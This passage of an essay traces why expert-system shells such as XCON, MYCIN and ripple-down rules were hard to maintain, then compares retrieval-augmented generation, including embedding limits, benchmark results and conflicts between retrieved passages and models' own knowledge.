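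In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer detail than DEC's staff normally worked out. Regular use began in January 1980. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON kept its facts about components separate from its rules. A database described each of the 420 parts by about eight properties. During the 1979 check, wrong descriptions went to an engineer at DEC and wrong rules went to McDermott. Someone could correct a description without knowing how the program reasoned, but correcting a rule was harder.

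### Goals inside the rules

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) prints a rule for installing circuit boards that connect terminals to the computer. The first of its eight conditions is that the current subtask is putting boards of this general type into their slots. The others concern the hardware, for example that enough slots are free. The rule's only action is to start another subtask, which checks that the cabinet's panel has room for the board's connections. McDermott counted only 480 of the 772 rules at that time as configuration rules. The other 292 held general knowledge that the program needed to use the configuration rules.

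An invented rule in XCON's style, used for teaching in the University of Texas at Austin's *OPS-5 Rules*, shows how closely the two kinds of knowledge mix. If the goal is to assign a power supply to a cabinet, and the cabinet needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of space, the program adds a power supply, subtracts 7 from the space, deletes the goal and sets a new goal for the power cord. One of the three conditions and two of the four actions serve only to control the order of work. To make the program do something else between the power supply and the cord, an editor at DEC would have to change this rule, although nothing about power supplies had changed.

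The engine adds a dependence between rules that is not written in any of them. OPS5 and its predecessor OPS4, the languages used for XCON, compare every rule with the current data on each cycle and apply one of those that match. XCON relied heavily on a policy of preferring the more specific rule. If one matching rule uses all the data that another uses plus more, it is applied first. It may then change the data so that the general rule no longer matches.

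This was convenient at first because McDermott could add an exception without changing the general rule. He found adding knowledge "straightforward" once he had it from the experts. In the first version, the rule that ended a subtask fired only when no other rule could, because every other rule in the subtask was more specific. The author of a new rule therefore had to know which existing rules it would take precedence over. McDermott had written those rules himself, so he was well placed to know this.

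Later maintainers did not have that advantage. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes an OPS5 program that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed instructions for scheduling the telescope. Eight months after it went into operation, its designer handed it to a colleague who had seen little of it before. OPS5 had two built-in policies for choosing among matching rules and did not let programmers write their own, so the designer had controlled the order in which rules fired mainly by putting goals into the rules' conditions.

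One rule in this program proposes pairs of exposures that the telescope could combine. Another deletes a pair if the first exposure serves only to find the target. If a maintainer adds the deleting rule to a program that lacked it, any other rule that requires such a pair may never fire, although nobody has edited it. The rule that proposes the pairs behaves as before.

Lindenmayer and colleagues suggested drawing an arrow from one rule to another wherever an action of the first could match a condition of the second. They proposed dividing the number of arrows by the square of the number of rules to measure *coupling*, the degree to which changing one part changes what others do. At a ratio of 1, any rule could interfere with any other. They had not yet built the software to draw the arrows, so they give no ratio for the Hubble program. The ratio measures the worst case, because two rules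 joined by an arrow may never interact on real data.

### Six thousand rules and a rewrite

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) calls maintenance the system's most serious drawback and cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year.

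The two percentages are close, which suggests that much of the editing followed changes in DEC's products. DEC kept bringing out new hardware, and any program that configured it would have needed new knowledge. XCON fails the local change test only to the extent that a change in one product forced people to repair rules about others. The remark that XCON was getting harder to change is some evidence that this happened, but neither percentage separates repairs from updates.

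*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) traces much of the difficulty of changing XCON to rules whose purpose had not been clearly specified. DEC's remedy was a new language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Anyone writing a rule in RIME declares which subtask it belongs to and which step it performs there, such as proposing an action, rejecting a proposal, choosing among those left or carrying one out. XCON had left much of this to the special-case policy. With the steps declared, someone editing the rule base can see that a new rule proposes an action and look for the rules that might reject it. Like NEOMYCIN, RIME gives control knowledge a place of its own.

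Soloway and colleagues assessed this design's potential while DEC was still writing the new version. The growth to 6,200 rules and the yearly turnover are measurements of the old XCON. The claim that RIME would make maintenance easier was a prediction based on its structure, since nobody had yet maintained a finished RIME system over several years.

Yen and colleagues went further in their own language, CLASP. A CLASP rule only calls a named operation, and each operation has its own declared policy for choosing among the ways to carry it out. For example, a car's status display should show every warning that applies, such as low brake fluid and low tyre pressure, but most other operations should use only one method. OPS5 had to use the same policy for everything, so rule writers had to adjust the conditions of their rules to get the other behaviour.

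### GARVAN-ES1 and the rule that kept growing

DEC's products changed too quickly for XCON to show whether a rule base would stabilise if its subject did not change. GARVAN-ES1 is a better test. It interpreted the results of thyroid hormone tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney and added a comment to help the patient's general practitioner. It entered routine use in 1984, and its developers maintained it until at least 1989. The laboratory equipment that supplied its data did not change in that time.

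The maintenance nevertheless never ended. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports that there was always another insight, conceptual error or significant addition. Rules that began as simple statements became long and confusing, and he reproduces one as it stood after three years of corrections.

In an invented example, a specialist explains that a patient has an overactive thyroid because the hormone level is high, and this becomes a rule. The next patient has a high level because of thyroid hormone tablets, so someone adds "and is not taking thyroid hormone". Pregnancy also raises some of the measurements, so someone adds another condition, with an exception for patients whose other results are clearly abnormal. Each addition fixes the case that prompted it but also changes the rule for every other patient, so the developers have to check the old cases again.

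Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who worked on the system, concluded in *Diabetes expert systems* (1990) that experts never report how they reach a decision. Experts justify why the decision is correct, and the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it. The specialist who cited the high hormone level was giving a good reason for this patient, compared with a healthy one, and had not been asked about tablets. Compton and Jansen did not think the specialists had been careless. The reason was accurate and adequate in its context, and the trouble came from storing it as a rule for all patients.

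Clancey had tried to add the reasons and strategies that MYCIN's rules left out. Compton and Jansen instead looked for a way to keep each reason in the context where the expert gave it.

### How ripple-down rules work

Their method, *ripple-down rules*, attaches a correction to the rule that made the mistake, so the correction applies only to cases that reach that rule. The software also keeps the case that prompted the correction. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates this with animals.

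The tree starts with a default, rule 0, which applies to everything and gives no answer in this example. The first animal croaks and breeds in water. The expert says it is a frog and gives croaking as the reason, and the software adds this as rule 1. The second animal has black spots, growls and suckles its young. Rule 1 does not match it, so the expert says it is a leopard and gives the black spots as the reason. The software adds this as rule 2, which the engine tests only if rule 1 does not match.

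The third animal croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and breeds in water. Rule 1 holds, so the program answers "frog", but the animal is a toad. The software now retrieves the frog that prompted rule 1, called that rule's *cornerstone case*, and shows how the two animals differ. The expert must choose at least one of the differences, say the short back legs. This becomes rule 3, an exception to rule 1. After a tiger and a panther, the tree looks like this:

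| Rule | When the engine tests it | Condition | Answer | Case kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | Croaks | Frog | The frog |
| 2 | If rule 1 fails | Black spots | Leopard | The leopard |
| 3 | If rule 1 holds | Short back legs | Toad | The toad |
| 4 | If rule 2 fails | Stripes | Tiger | The tiger |
| 5 | If rule 2 holds | Black coat | Panther | The panther |

The last rule that holds gives the answer. In the method's pure form, nobody ever deletes or rewrites a rule.

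Adding rule 3 could not affect the leopard, because an animal that does not croak never reaches it. It could not affect the stored frog either, because the expert had to choose a feature that the frog lacked. This is a strong result on the local change test, and the expert does not need to know what the rest of the tree contains. However, the method protects only stored cases. A short-legged frog that the program had named correctly a week earlier would not have been stored, because it prompted no new rule, and it would now be classified as a toad.

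### Results and costs

When the group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, about 650 rules became about 550 simpler ones. People went from developing about two rules a day to ten an hour. Some of this gain probably came from several years' experience with the same subject, since the first version had already shown which cases were difficult. The number of rules per hour also doesn't measure how much each rule achieves.

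Richards describes PEIRS, which wrote comments on pathology laboratory reports, as the first ripple-down rules system in routine use. With little or no help from a knowledge engineer, domain experts could add rules while reviewing reports much as they would have anyway. According to Menzies, the users of PEIRS budgeted permanently for maintenance and expected an expert to check its output and change some rules every day. They no longer expected to finish the knowledge base. Richards credits the commercial success of ripple-down rules to combining maintenance with everyday work.

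One drawback is repetition. Suppose the owner of the animal tree also wants to know whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal. The tree gives only one answer per case, so an expert would have to override each of the five rules with a combined answer, bringing the total to ten rules. A later version, which follows every branch and can give several answers, needs eight. In a medical tree, a newly discovered side effect of a drug might need a separate correction in every branch that patients on the drug can reach. MYCIN's paired rules about circumstantial evidence had a similar fault.

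The tree also depends on the order in which cases arrive. Written out in full, rule 5 classifies an animal as a panther if it does not croak, has black spots and has a black coat. The condition about croaking is there only because the frog came first. Similarly, the order of conditions in MYCIN's rules reflected a plan for asking questions. Order can also change the size of the tree. In one of Richards's comparisons, the tree needs six rules if the leopard comes before the toad and five if the toad comes first.

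Such a rule is a poor source for a textbook or for a program with another task, so the method makes local changes easier but does much worse on the reuse test. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a program that also uses the stored cases to warn the user whenever a new case differs from those it has seen. Experts then need not write rules for combinations that hardly ever occur. The evaluation used a simulated expert because the data sets were too large for human experts to handle easily.

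### The dispute over situated cognition

Compton's explanation of GARVAN-ES1 was part of a wider challenge, *situated cognition*. Its supporters held that people produce knowledge in response to the situation they are in, and that their statements of that knowledge do not drive their thinking. Menzies quotes Clancey, a supporter by this time, as holding that every action interprets the current situation in the light of the person's whole history. If so, the shared ontologies and problem-solving methods of the previous decade described old situations, and builders should not expect them to save much work in new ones.

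Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, replied in *Cognitive Science* in 1993. They argued that existing symbolic programs could already act well in complex and quickly changing surroundings, and that most of the systems cited as examples of situated action were themselves symbolic, because they contained internal patterns that stood for things outside. In their view, the need to respond to context was no reason to abandon written rules and representations.

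The reply is persuasive about representation, and ripple-down rules support it, since a tree of exceptions is a symbolic program that accounts for context. But it leaves open whether a description from one project reduces the work on the next. Clancey himself warned against confusing the theory of human intelligence with the practical question of how to collect knowledge. Menzies took a middle position: he kept symbolic descriptions but expected to revise them constantly, and he wanted to measure how much reusing them helped.

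His evidence is mixed. If knowledge of a stable subject approached a final form, the growth of GARVAN-ES1 should have levelled off. Its size over time fitted a straight line and a flattening curve about equally well, and the institute retired the system before the two could be told apart. Size is an awkward measure in any case, because a rule base can keep growing long after its advice has nearly stopped improving. Menzies cites experiments by Jason Catlett in which programs learned decision trees from either half or all of the available examples. Trees learned from all the examples were on average 53 per cent larger, but the error fell by only about 1 per cent.

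Menzies describes a study of reuse by Corbridge and colleagues in which people extracted medical knowledge from transcripts of a doctor's interview. Those who worked from a mature KADS model of diagnosis did not do significantly better than those who had a deliberately vague one. By contrast, Marques and colleagues built nine applications from a library of 13 reusable methods, and development took between 1 and 17 days with the library, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. Menzies objected that this study had not controlled the quality of the finished programs, so some of the time saved might have come from building less, though the difference is large for that to explain it all.

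Menzies therefore called for a controlled experiment on how well the competing tools, including ripple-down rules, coped with changing knowledge. Three years later, Menzies (1999) added in *Knowledge maintenance* that whatever people use to maintain a knowledge base needs maintenance too. In ripple-down rules, this applies to the stored cases. If a laboratory adopts a new test with a different normal range, the old cases no longer show what a healthy patient's results look like, but the software will keep comparing new patients with them.

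## Why shells declined: missing knowledge, cost and other explanations

By the time Menzies called for a controlled comparison of tools in 1996, many of the companies that sold them had failed or reorganised. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a 1985 forecast that sales of artificial intelligence products would exceed $4.2 billion in 1990, including $810 million from expert systems. The real market was about a tenth of the predicted size, according to *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gaines also traced the companies behind more than 60 shells on a list kept at Carnegie Mellon University and found that most no longer existed.

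Hidden dependencies like those in MYCIN and XCON may be one reason shells declined. In the mid-1980s, John McCarthy and Douglas Lenat pointed to another weakness, the lack of everyday knowledge that nobody had thought to write down.

### A patient with cholera

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of having reached their limits. A brittle system fails sharply and without warning on cases just outside those its builders planned for.

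If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera drains the body of fluid and can kill within a day. MYCIN was built for meningitis and blood infections, and an intestinal infection is only just outside that field, but the program still accepts the case and presents its advice as usual.

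McCarthy looked for the cause in MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its rules can refer to. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could state that a treatment is useless if the patient dies first. MYCIN had just enough knowledge of cholera to give an answer, but it handled completely unfamiliar organisms more safely. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the group had finished MYCIN, and anyone who typed in its bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the doctor would know to look elsewhere.

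It is debatable how much of MYCIN's failure on cholera comes from a lack of common sense. Everyone knows that antibiotics cannot help a patient who has already died, but how quickly cholera kills is a medical fact. MYCIN's builders could have added a rule about replacing fluids. That would have fixed the advice on cholera, but other gaps like it would have remained until someone found them.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain why writing knowledge as explicit rules doesn't prevent such failures. The rules in systems like MYCIN are specialised for one task and often do not specify the limits of what they cover. A program could have worked out those limits from a model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments help, but MYCIN had no such model. Its builders could put everyday assumptions into the rules, as they did with the age condition in the alcoholism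 rule, but they had to think of each one beforehand.

McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be right to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some thought so, provided someone kept it up to date with new tests and drugs. Others thought it unusable except for experiments, because it did not recognise its own limitations. In the discussion after his lecture, printed at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, a questioner suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that he could not say for certain whether MYCIN needed it too.

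### Cyc

Lenat thought programs did need common-sense knowledge. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposes a store of it to remedy two limits on large software, its brittleness and the labour it takes to build. For example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases has nothing to stop it looking for a disease when someone enters a description of a rusty car. *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*, a later paper on the project, lists knowledge that would help, such as "Wet metal may rust" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

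Lenat and Mary Shepherd began writing such knowledge in 1984. Lenat (1995) recalls that they expected little chance of success but saw no alternative. They first had to work out how to represent time, space, causes, substances, intentions and beliefs, and how a program could reason about them efficiently. They planned to hand-write only a "critical mass" of knowledge, large enough for the program to start learning from text in the mid-1990s.

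Cyc (2021), the company's own account, reports that 35 years of work produced tens of millions of rules. It describes people still painstakingly identifying and formalising them, so learning from text had not made that labour unnecessary. The number of rules is little evidence of whether Cyc made expert systems less brittle. Testing that would require comparing the same expert system with and without Cyc. The DARPA trial did not make this comparison, since SRI's team at first left out the axioms, which a program would have needed to fall back on common sense.

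Bobrow and colleagues gave builders the opposite advice. They regarded a problem that depended mostly on common sense as a "tar pit" to avoid, and recommended routine tasks that took an expert an hour or two.

### Forsythe and Collins

While McCarthy and Lenat asked which knowledge was missing, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the people who built expert systems to study how it came to be left out. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989), which she wrote with Buchanan, one of MYCIN's creators, reports problems in how knowledge engineers interviewed experts and in what they thought they were collecting.

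Forsythe later observed and interviewed engineers at several academic laboratories. Roy summarises her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course on the history of computing. The engineers treated knowledge as something an expert has and a novice lacks. They assumed it sat in the expert's head, consisted of formal rules and could be drawn out in an interview, and they often took one expert to represent a whole field. A social scientist would also look for knowledge in the way a workplace is organised, and would watch people work to check what they say about their work. On a hospital ward, for instance, nurses may start replacing a cholera patient's fluids before anyone asks about antibiotics. An engineer who interviewed only the antibiotics specialist might never hear about this.

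The history of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, supports her point about single experts. According to Bobrow and colleagues, its developers learned late in the project that their expert's style differed greatly from that of several others in the field. But the same article advises builders to watch experts solve problems rather than have them describe the process, and to bring in several experts early. The MYCIN group had also worked through real cases. So Forsythe saw a common habit that builders could avoid, and her fieldwork in a few laboratories could not show how many systems failed because of it.

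Roy objects that the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge came largely from their tools, since other artificial intelligence researchers had a broader one. If Roy is right, shells contributed to the omissions, because they fixed the notation before the first interview, and engineers who had to deliver rules would listen for rules.

In *Artificial Experts*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1990) argues that nobody can reproduce in symbols what every community knows, but that people give machines abilities through the way they fit them into society. He drew partly on his experience of building an expert system that taught people to grow semiconductor crystals, and he applied the argument even to pocket calculators. We credit a calculator with arithmetic, but it does only part of the job, because its user chooses the right sum, notices an absurd result and knows how many decimal places matter.

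MYCIN's good results in formal evaluations also depended partly on people. It accepted only single words and standard phrases, so a person had to examine the patient, translate the findings into its terms, and then judge whether its advice made sense. On this view, a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another with the same rules, because the staff make up for different shortcomings. Some builders planned for this dependence on people. Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path in copiers, was an assistant to an engineer because its developers expected some design knowledge to be missing at every stage.

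### The rival explanations

Hidden coupling is most convincing as an explanation for trouble that came late. An expert system could work well for years while every correction added dependences that only its authors understood, and the cost of changing it rose as it grew, as XCON's did. Hidden coupling would also explain why early demonstrations were so encouraging, since SACON and CLOT were small and the people who had written their rules were still there.

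The effort of acquiring knowledge could have stopped many projects before they reached that stage. It took Digital more than 50 person-years to turn XCON from a prototype into a product. The part a shell supplied ready-made also took little effort to build. In the Dipmeter Advisor, the inference engine and knowledge base together took up about 30 per cent of the program's memory and the user interface 42 per cent, so even a perfect engine would have saved its developers only a small share of the work.

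More money would not have helped, however, if the knowledge was tacit. If Compton and Jansen were right that experts justify their decisions instead of reporting how they reached them, a larger budget would only have produced more justifications. Forsythe and Collins strengthen this explanation by arguing that some of the knowledge was never in any one expert's head.

The last group of explanations concerns organisations and money. Management nearly cancelled XCON three times because people expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes, although Bobrow and colleagues heard that the finished system repaid its development cost every few months. Darn, a Xerox system, helped technicians repair a disk unit that took up 30 to 50 per cent of the repair group's resources. After three months' work, the project paused for another three, during which Xerox replaced the disk with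 a model that had a single circuit board. Technicians could simply swap the board, so the knowledge base became worthless although nothing was wrong with its rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the MYCIN group retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978 without trying it on the wards, despite its good results.

### What became of the early systems

Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and traced an important subset of them by telephone. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. The short-lived ones had generally not failed to meet their technical or economic objectives. The most important causes appeared to be managerial:

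- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep its developers;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

These results count against any explanation in which the programs did not work, and they favour the organisational one. They are weaker evidence against the other explanations, because Gill's categories describe how a system ended, and one ending can have several causes. Losing a developer ends a system only if nobody else can maintain the rules, and hidden coupling would cause that. To a manager, a rule base that only its author understands looks like a staffing problem. Users may also reject a system because they have noticed that it is brittle.

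The catalogue was selective too. It listed applications that companies had built and made known, so the survey would have missed projects that ran out of money while still collecting knowledge. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, faced the same difficulty because it began with published incidents, which over-represent systems mature enough to reach the news. It therefore also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI, asking for cases in which their organisation had carried on with a system they thought it should have abandoned. Gill's division into thriving and disused systems does not identify such cases. It is also hard to say whether a survival rate of a third over five years is low without knowing the rate for ordinary business software.

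In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002), Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen give more detail on eight systems they helped develop at Nokia from 1986 onwards.

| System | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants | A separate company took it over in 1989 and still sold it |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | The design rules were too hard to maintain; the graphical interface survived |
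| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Users preferred to adjust plans by hand; it became a visual tool |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | The rules could not produce varied enough designs, and correcting them by hand was clumsy; trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Staff used it for several hundred deliveries, until the fixed-line business shrank |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In production use until about 1992 |
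| DXLib | Finding relevant documentation | Still part of product deliveries |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | A bank used its few thousand rules, which were difficult to check and maintain |

No single explanation covers these cases. Missing or unmanageable knowledge hurt RFT and CabCon, while DXCON ended for commercial reasons. The parts of RFT and Nokia Planner that lasted were those that let people do the work themselves, as we would expect from Collins's argument. NICAD, one of the longest-lived systems, recorded which attributes depended on which others, so changing one dimension of a plant updated the rest, much as in a spreadsheet. This made its dependences visible, but eight systems are too few to show that this is why it survived.

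The Nokia cases also show that developers could drop a shell and keep the expert system. NICAD's developers started in KEE and later moved to C, and CabCon's built prototypes in three different shells before writing the production version in C. Both teams used shells to work out what the program should do. Companies that sold shells would lose such customers even when the projects went well.

Other evidence suggests that the technology spread while the market for it collapsed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, with 97 per cent of the papers dating from 1986 or later. A published report shows that a system was put into use, but not that it stayed in use. Gaines notes that people stopped calling rule engines artificial intelligence once they became part of ordinary business software. At Eli Lilly, an expert system took over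 the monitoring of fermentation tanks from a specialist, saving him 40 hours a month. It paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not interpret a tank, so it did have a way of signalling its limits. Companies also found other ways to get expertise to their staff, through online training and, from the mid-1990s, the World Wide Web.

### What language models change

Language models learn most of what they know by training on text, so nobody has to interview an expert for each fact. On one reading, this removes the bottleneck that held expert systems back. Lenat had hoped for something similar, but he thought a program would need a large hand-written store of knowledge before it could learn by reading. On the other reading, language models are valuable because they capture what rules could not express. If someone could write the rules for a task, an ordinary program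 would do it more cheaply and predictably, so a model is worth its cost mainly for tasks whose rules nobody can write.

The explanations differ on whether there was too much missing knowledge to write down or whether it could not be written down at all. The success of language models does not settle this, because training on text avoids both obstacles. Their success is evidence against a strong version of Collins's claim, since text consists of symbols and models have learned much of what communities know from it. A weaker version, that people could not have written this knowledge as rules, is still plausible.

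The lack of common sense that McCarthy and Lenat described is therefore mostly a problem of the old systems. A current language model asked about cholera will normally put replacing fluids first. McCarthy's other complaint, that programs do not recognise their limits, still applies and may be harder to deal with. A doctor could learn from MYCIN's documentation that it covered blood infections and meningitis. No comparable list exists for a language model, and because it answers fluently on thousands of subjects, users have little reason to expect a gap in its next answer.

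The effort of acquiring knowledge has fallen most for what people have already published. A company's own practices, such as which customers may return goods late, are often not in any training text, so someone still has to write them down. Forsythe's warning applies to that person as it did to the knowledge engineers, because instructions based on an interview with one manager may leave out what the rest of the staff do. The instructions may also bring back hidden coupling, since their writers can leave an assumption unstated as easily as MYCIN's developers did.

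The organisational explanation depends least on the technology. A language model could have read the manuals for Darn's disk unit in seconds, which would have saved the three months of work on the prototype. But the knowledge would still have become useless when Xerox replaced the disk, and someone would have had to notice any old manuals left in the document store and remove them.

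## Retrieval: changing the documents under a fixed model

Like expert system shells, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to let people change a system's knowledge without changing the program that uses it, but with documents in place of rules. When someone replaces a document, several steps between the document store and the reply determine whether the answers change as intended.

### From a question to an answer

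Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and a design whose outline is still common:

1. *Split.* Software cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words.
2. *Embed.* A neural network called the retriever converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. It does the same for the user's question, and its training makes a question's list resemble those of the passages that answer it.
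3. *Score.* The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A higher total means a closer match.
4. *Select.* It keeps the k passages with the highest scores. In this design k was usually five or ten.
5. *Generate.* The language model receives the question and the selected passages and writes an answer.

In the 2020 design the scores also counted in the last step. The software turned them into weights, the model worked out from each passage separately how likely an answer was, and the system added up the results:

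P(answer | question) ≈ sum over the k passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.6 and makes a name 90 per cent likely, and another has a weight of 0.4 and makes it 20 per cent likely. The name's overall probability is then 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Many current systems instead put all the passages into the prompt together. The model combines them internally, and no formula shows how much each one contributed.

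Lewis and colleagues also tried replacing the documents. They built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates. The table shows how often the system named the right person.

| Index | Office-holders of 2016 | Office-holders of 2018 |
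|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers changed with the documents, even though nobody had retrained the model. But both indexes covered the same subjects in the same style, so this was more a test of updating knowledge than of moving to a new domain.

### Agents that search for themselves

The 2020 system searched once and used the question as its query. In 2026, search is one of the tools an agent can call. The agent writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, and then either answers or searches again with a different query. To find the birthplace of a film's director, it can look up the director and then the birthplace. MYCIN's backward chaining also worked from a goal to the facts it required, but its rules specified the intermediate goals. In the agent, the model chooses them, so much of the control knowledge is in the model's weights.

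Models with the same search tool use it differently. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) let agents make up to eight searches over 21 million Wikipedia passages. On two-step questions whose answers had been removed from the index, the small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 1.4 searches, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 3.3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 6.4. With the full index, Opus 5.5 got 58 per cent of these questions right and Qwen3-8B got 28 per cent. Repeated search probably accounts for some of that gap, but the models also differ in what they learned in training.

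Some agents don't use embeddings. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) studies agents that search the documents directly, in collections ranging from about 5,000 scientific abstracts to all 21 million Wikipedia passages.

### What the retriever treats as a match

A retriever learns from examples which passages go with which questions. If someone replaces the documents but keeps the retriever, it still matches passages to questions the way it learned to, which may not suit the new material.

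BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 queries, tests retrievers on material where similar wording is a poor guide to relevance. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains how its builders made one large part. They took questions from the Stack Exchange forums, followed the links in good answers and stored the linked pages as the correct results. They then added pages on the same topic that did not help answer the question. Other parts ask for a solved problem that uses the same method as the query, so a programming puzzle about coins might match one about train routes, which a retriever that goes by topic will miss.

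Language models can partly fix this. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that retrieval on the benchmark works much better when a language model expands the original queries. According to *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (2025), the leading systems also combine embeddings with BM25, an older method that scores shared words, and with two *rerankers*. A reranker reads the question and a passage together, which is too slow for a whole document store but practical for a shortlist.

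Embeddings also have a mathematical limit, derived in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a user might want any set of k passages from a store. Each set needs a query embedding that scores its k passages clearly higher than all the others. The query embeddings for different sets must lie a minimum distance apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many such points. If "clearly higher" means by at least 0.2, there can be at most 11^d possible sets. At that margin, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to return any set of 100 passages out of a million, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

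To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 profiles of invented people and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. Even the best embedding models struggled to place 20 per cent of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, came close to a perfect score because the questions and profiles used the same words for the liked items. In a smaller version of the test, BM25's score fell by 89 per cent when the researchers replaced those items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses".

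Training a model on similar profiles hardly helped, so unfamiliar material was not the reason for the failure. The theorem does not fully explain it either, because the embedding models also could not solve the smaller version, whose 46 profiles fit into 12 dimensions in principle. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) argues that training may fail to find good query embeddings even where the geometry allows them, so longer embeddings might not be enough. A language model can avoid the problem if the collection is small enough to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly.

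### When a passage contradicts the model

The model may already hold a different answer in its weights from the one in the retrieved passage. *ClashEval* (2024) tested earlier models on cases in which either the passage or the model's own answer was right, but not both. When only the passage was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each followed it 90 per cent of the time. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still gave the passage's wrong answer 61 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 31 per cent. Replacing documents works because models generally follow them, which is also why a wrong document can do damage.

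*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several other studies, which found quite different rates. In one from 2021, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and the model kept its stored answer 47 per cent of the time. In one from 2024, researchers gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models followed them 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes this difference to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test of a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on tasks that called for its own knowledge. Accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

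Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, measured how far documents shifted the answers of ten open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models' answers generally shifted less, although size explained just under half of the variation. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) likewise describes large models that sometimes reject passages because the passages contradict what the models learned in training.

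The fluency of the text and the choice of model can therefore influence whether a corrected document changes the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a system that attaches a confidence to the model's own fact, gives both the model's answer and the passage's in the reply, and uses an explicit number to set how far to trust the passage. A hospital could set that number high for its own guidelines and lower for pages from the open web.

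### When the passages do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish wrong answers caused by the model misusing good passages from those caused by inadequate passages. They call a context *sufficient* if it contains all the information needed for a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage that mentions Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

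Models often answered even when the passages were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84 per cent of the questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure fell from 100 to 19 per cent. With insufficient passages the best models were still right 35 to 62 per cent of the time, partly because they already knew the answer or could fill a gap in the passages. A system that refused to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used a sufficiency check together with the model's own confidence to choose which questions to answer, which raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by up to 10 per cent.

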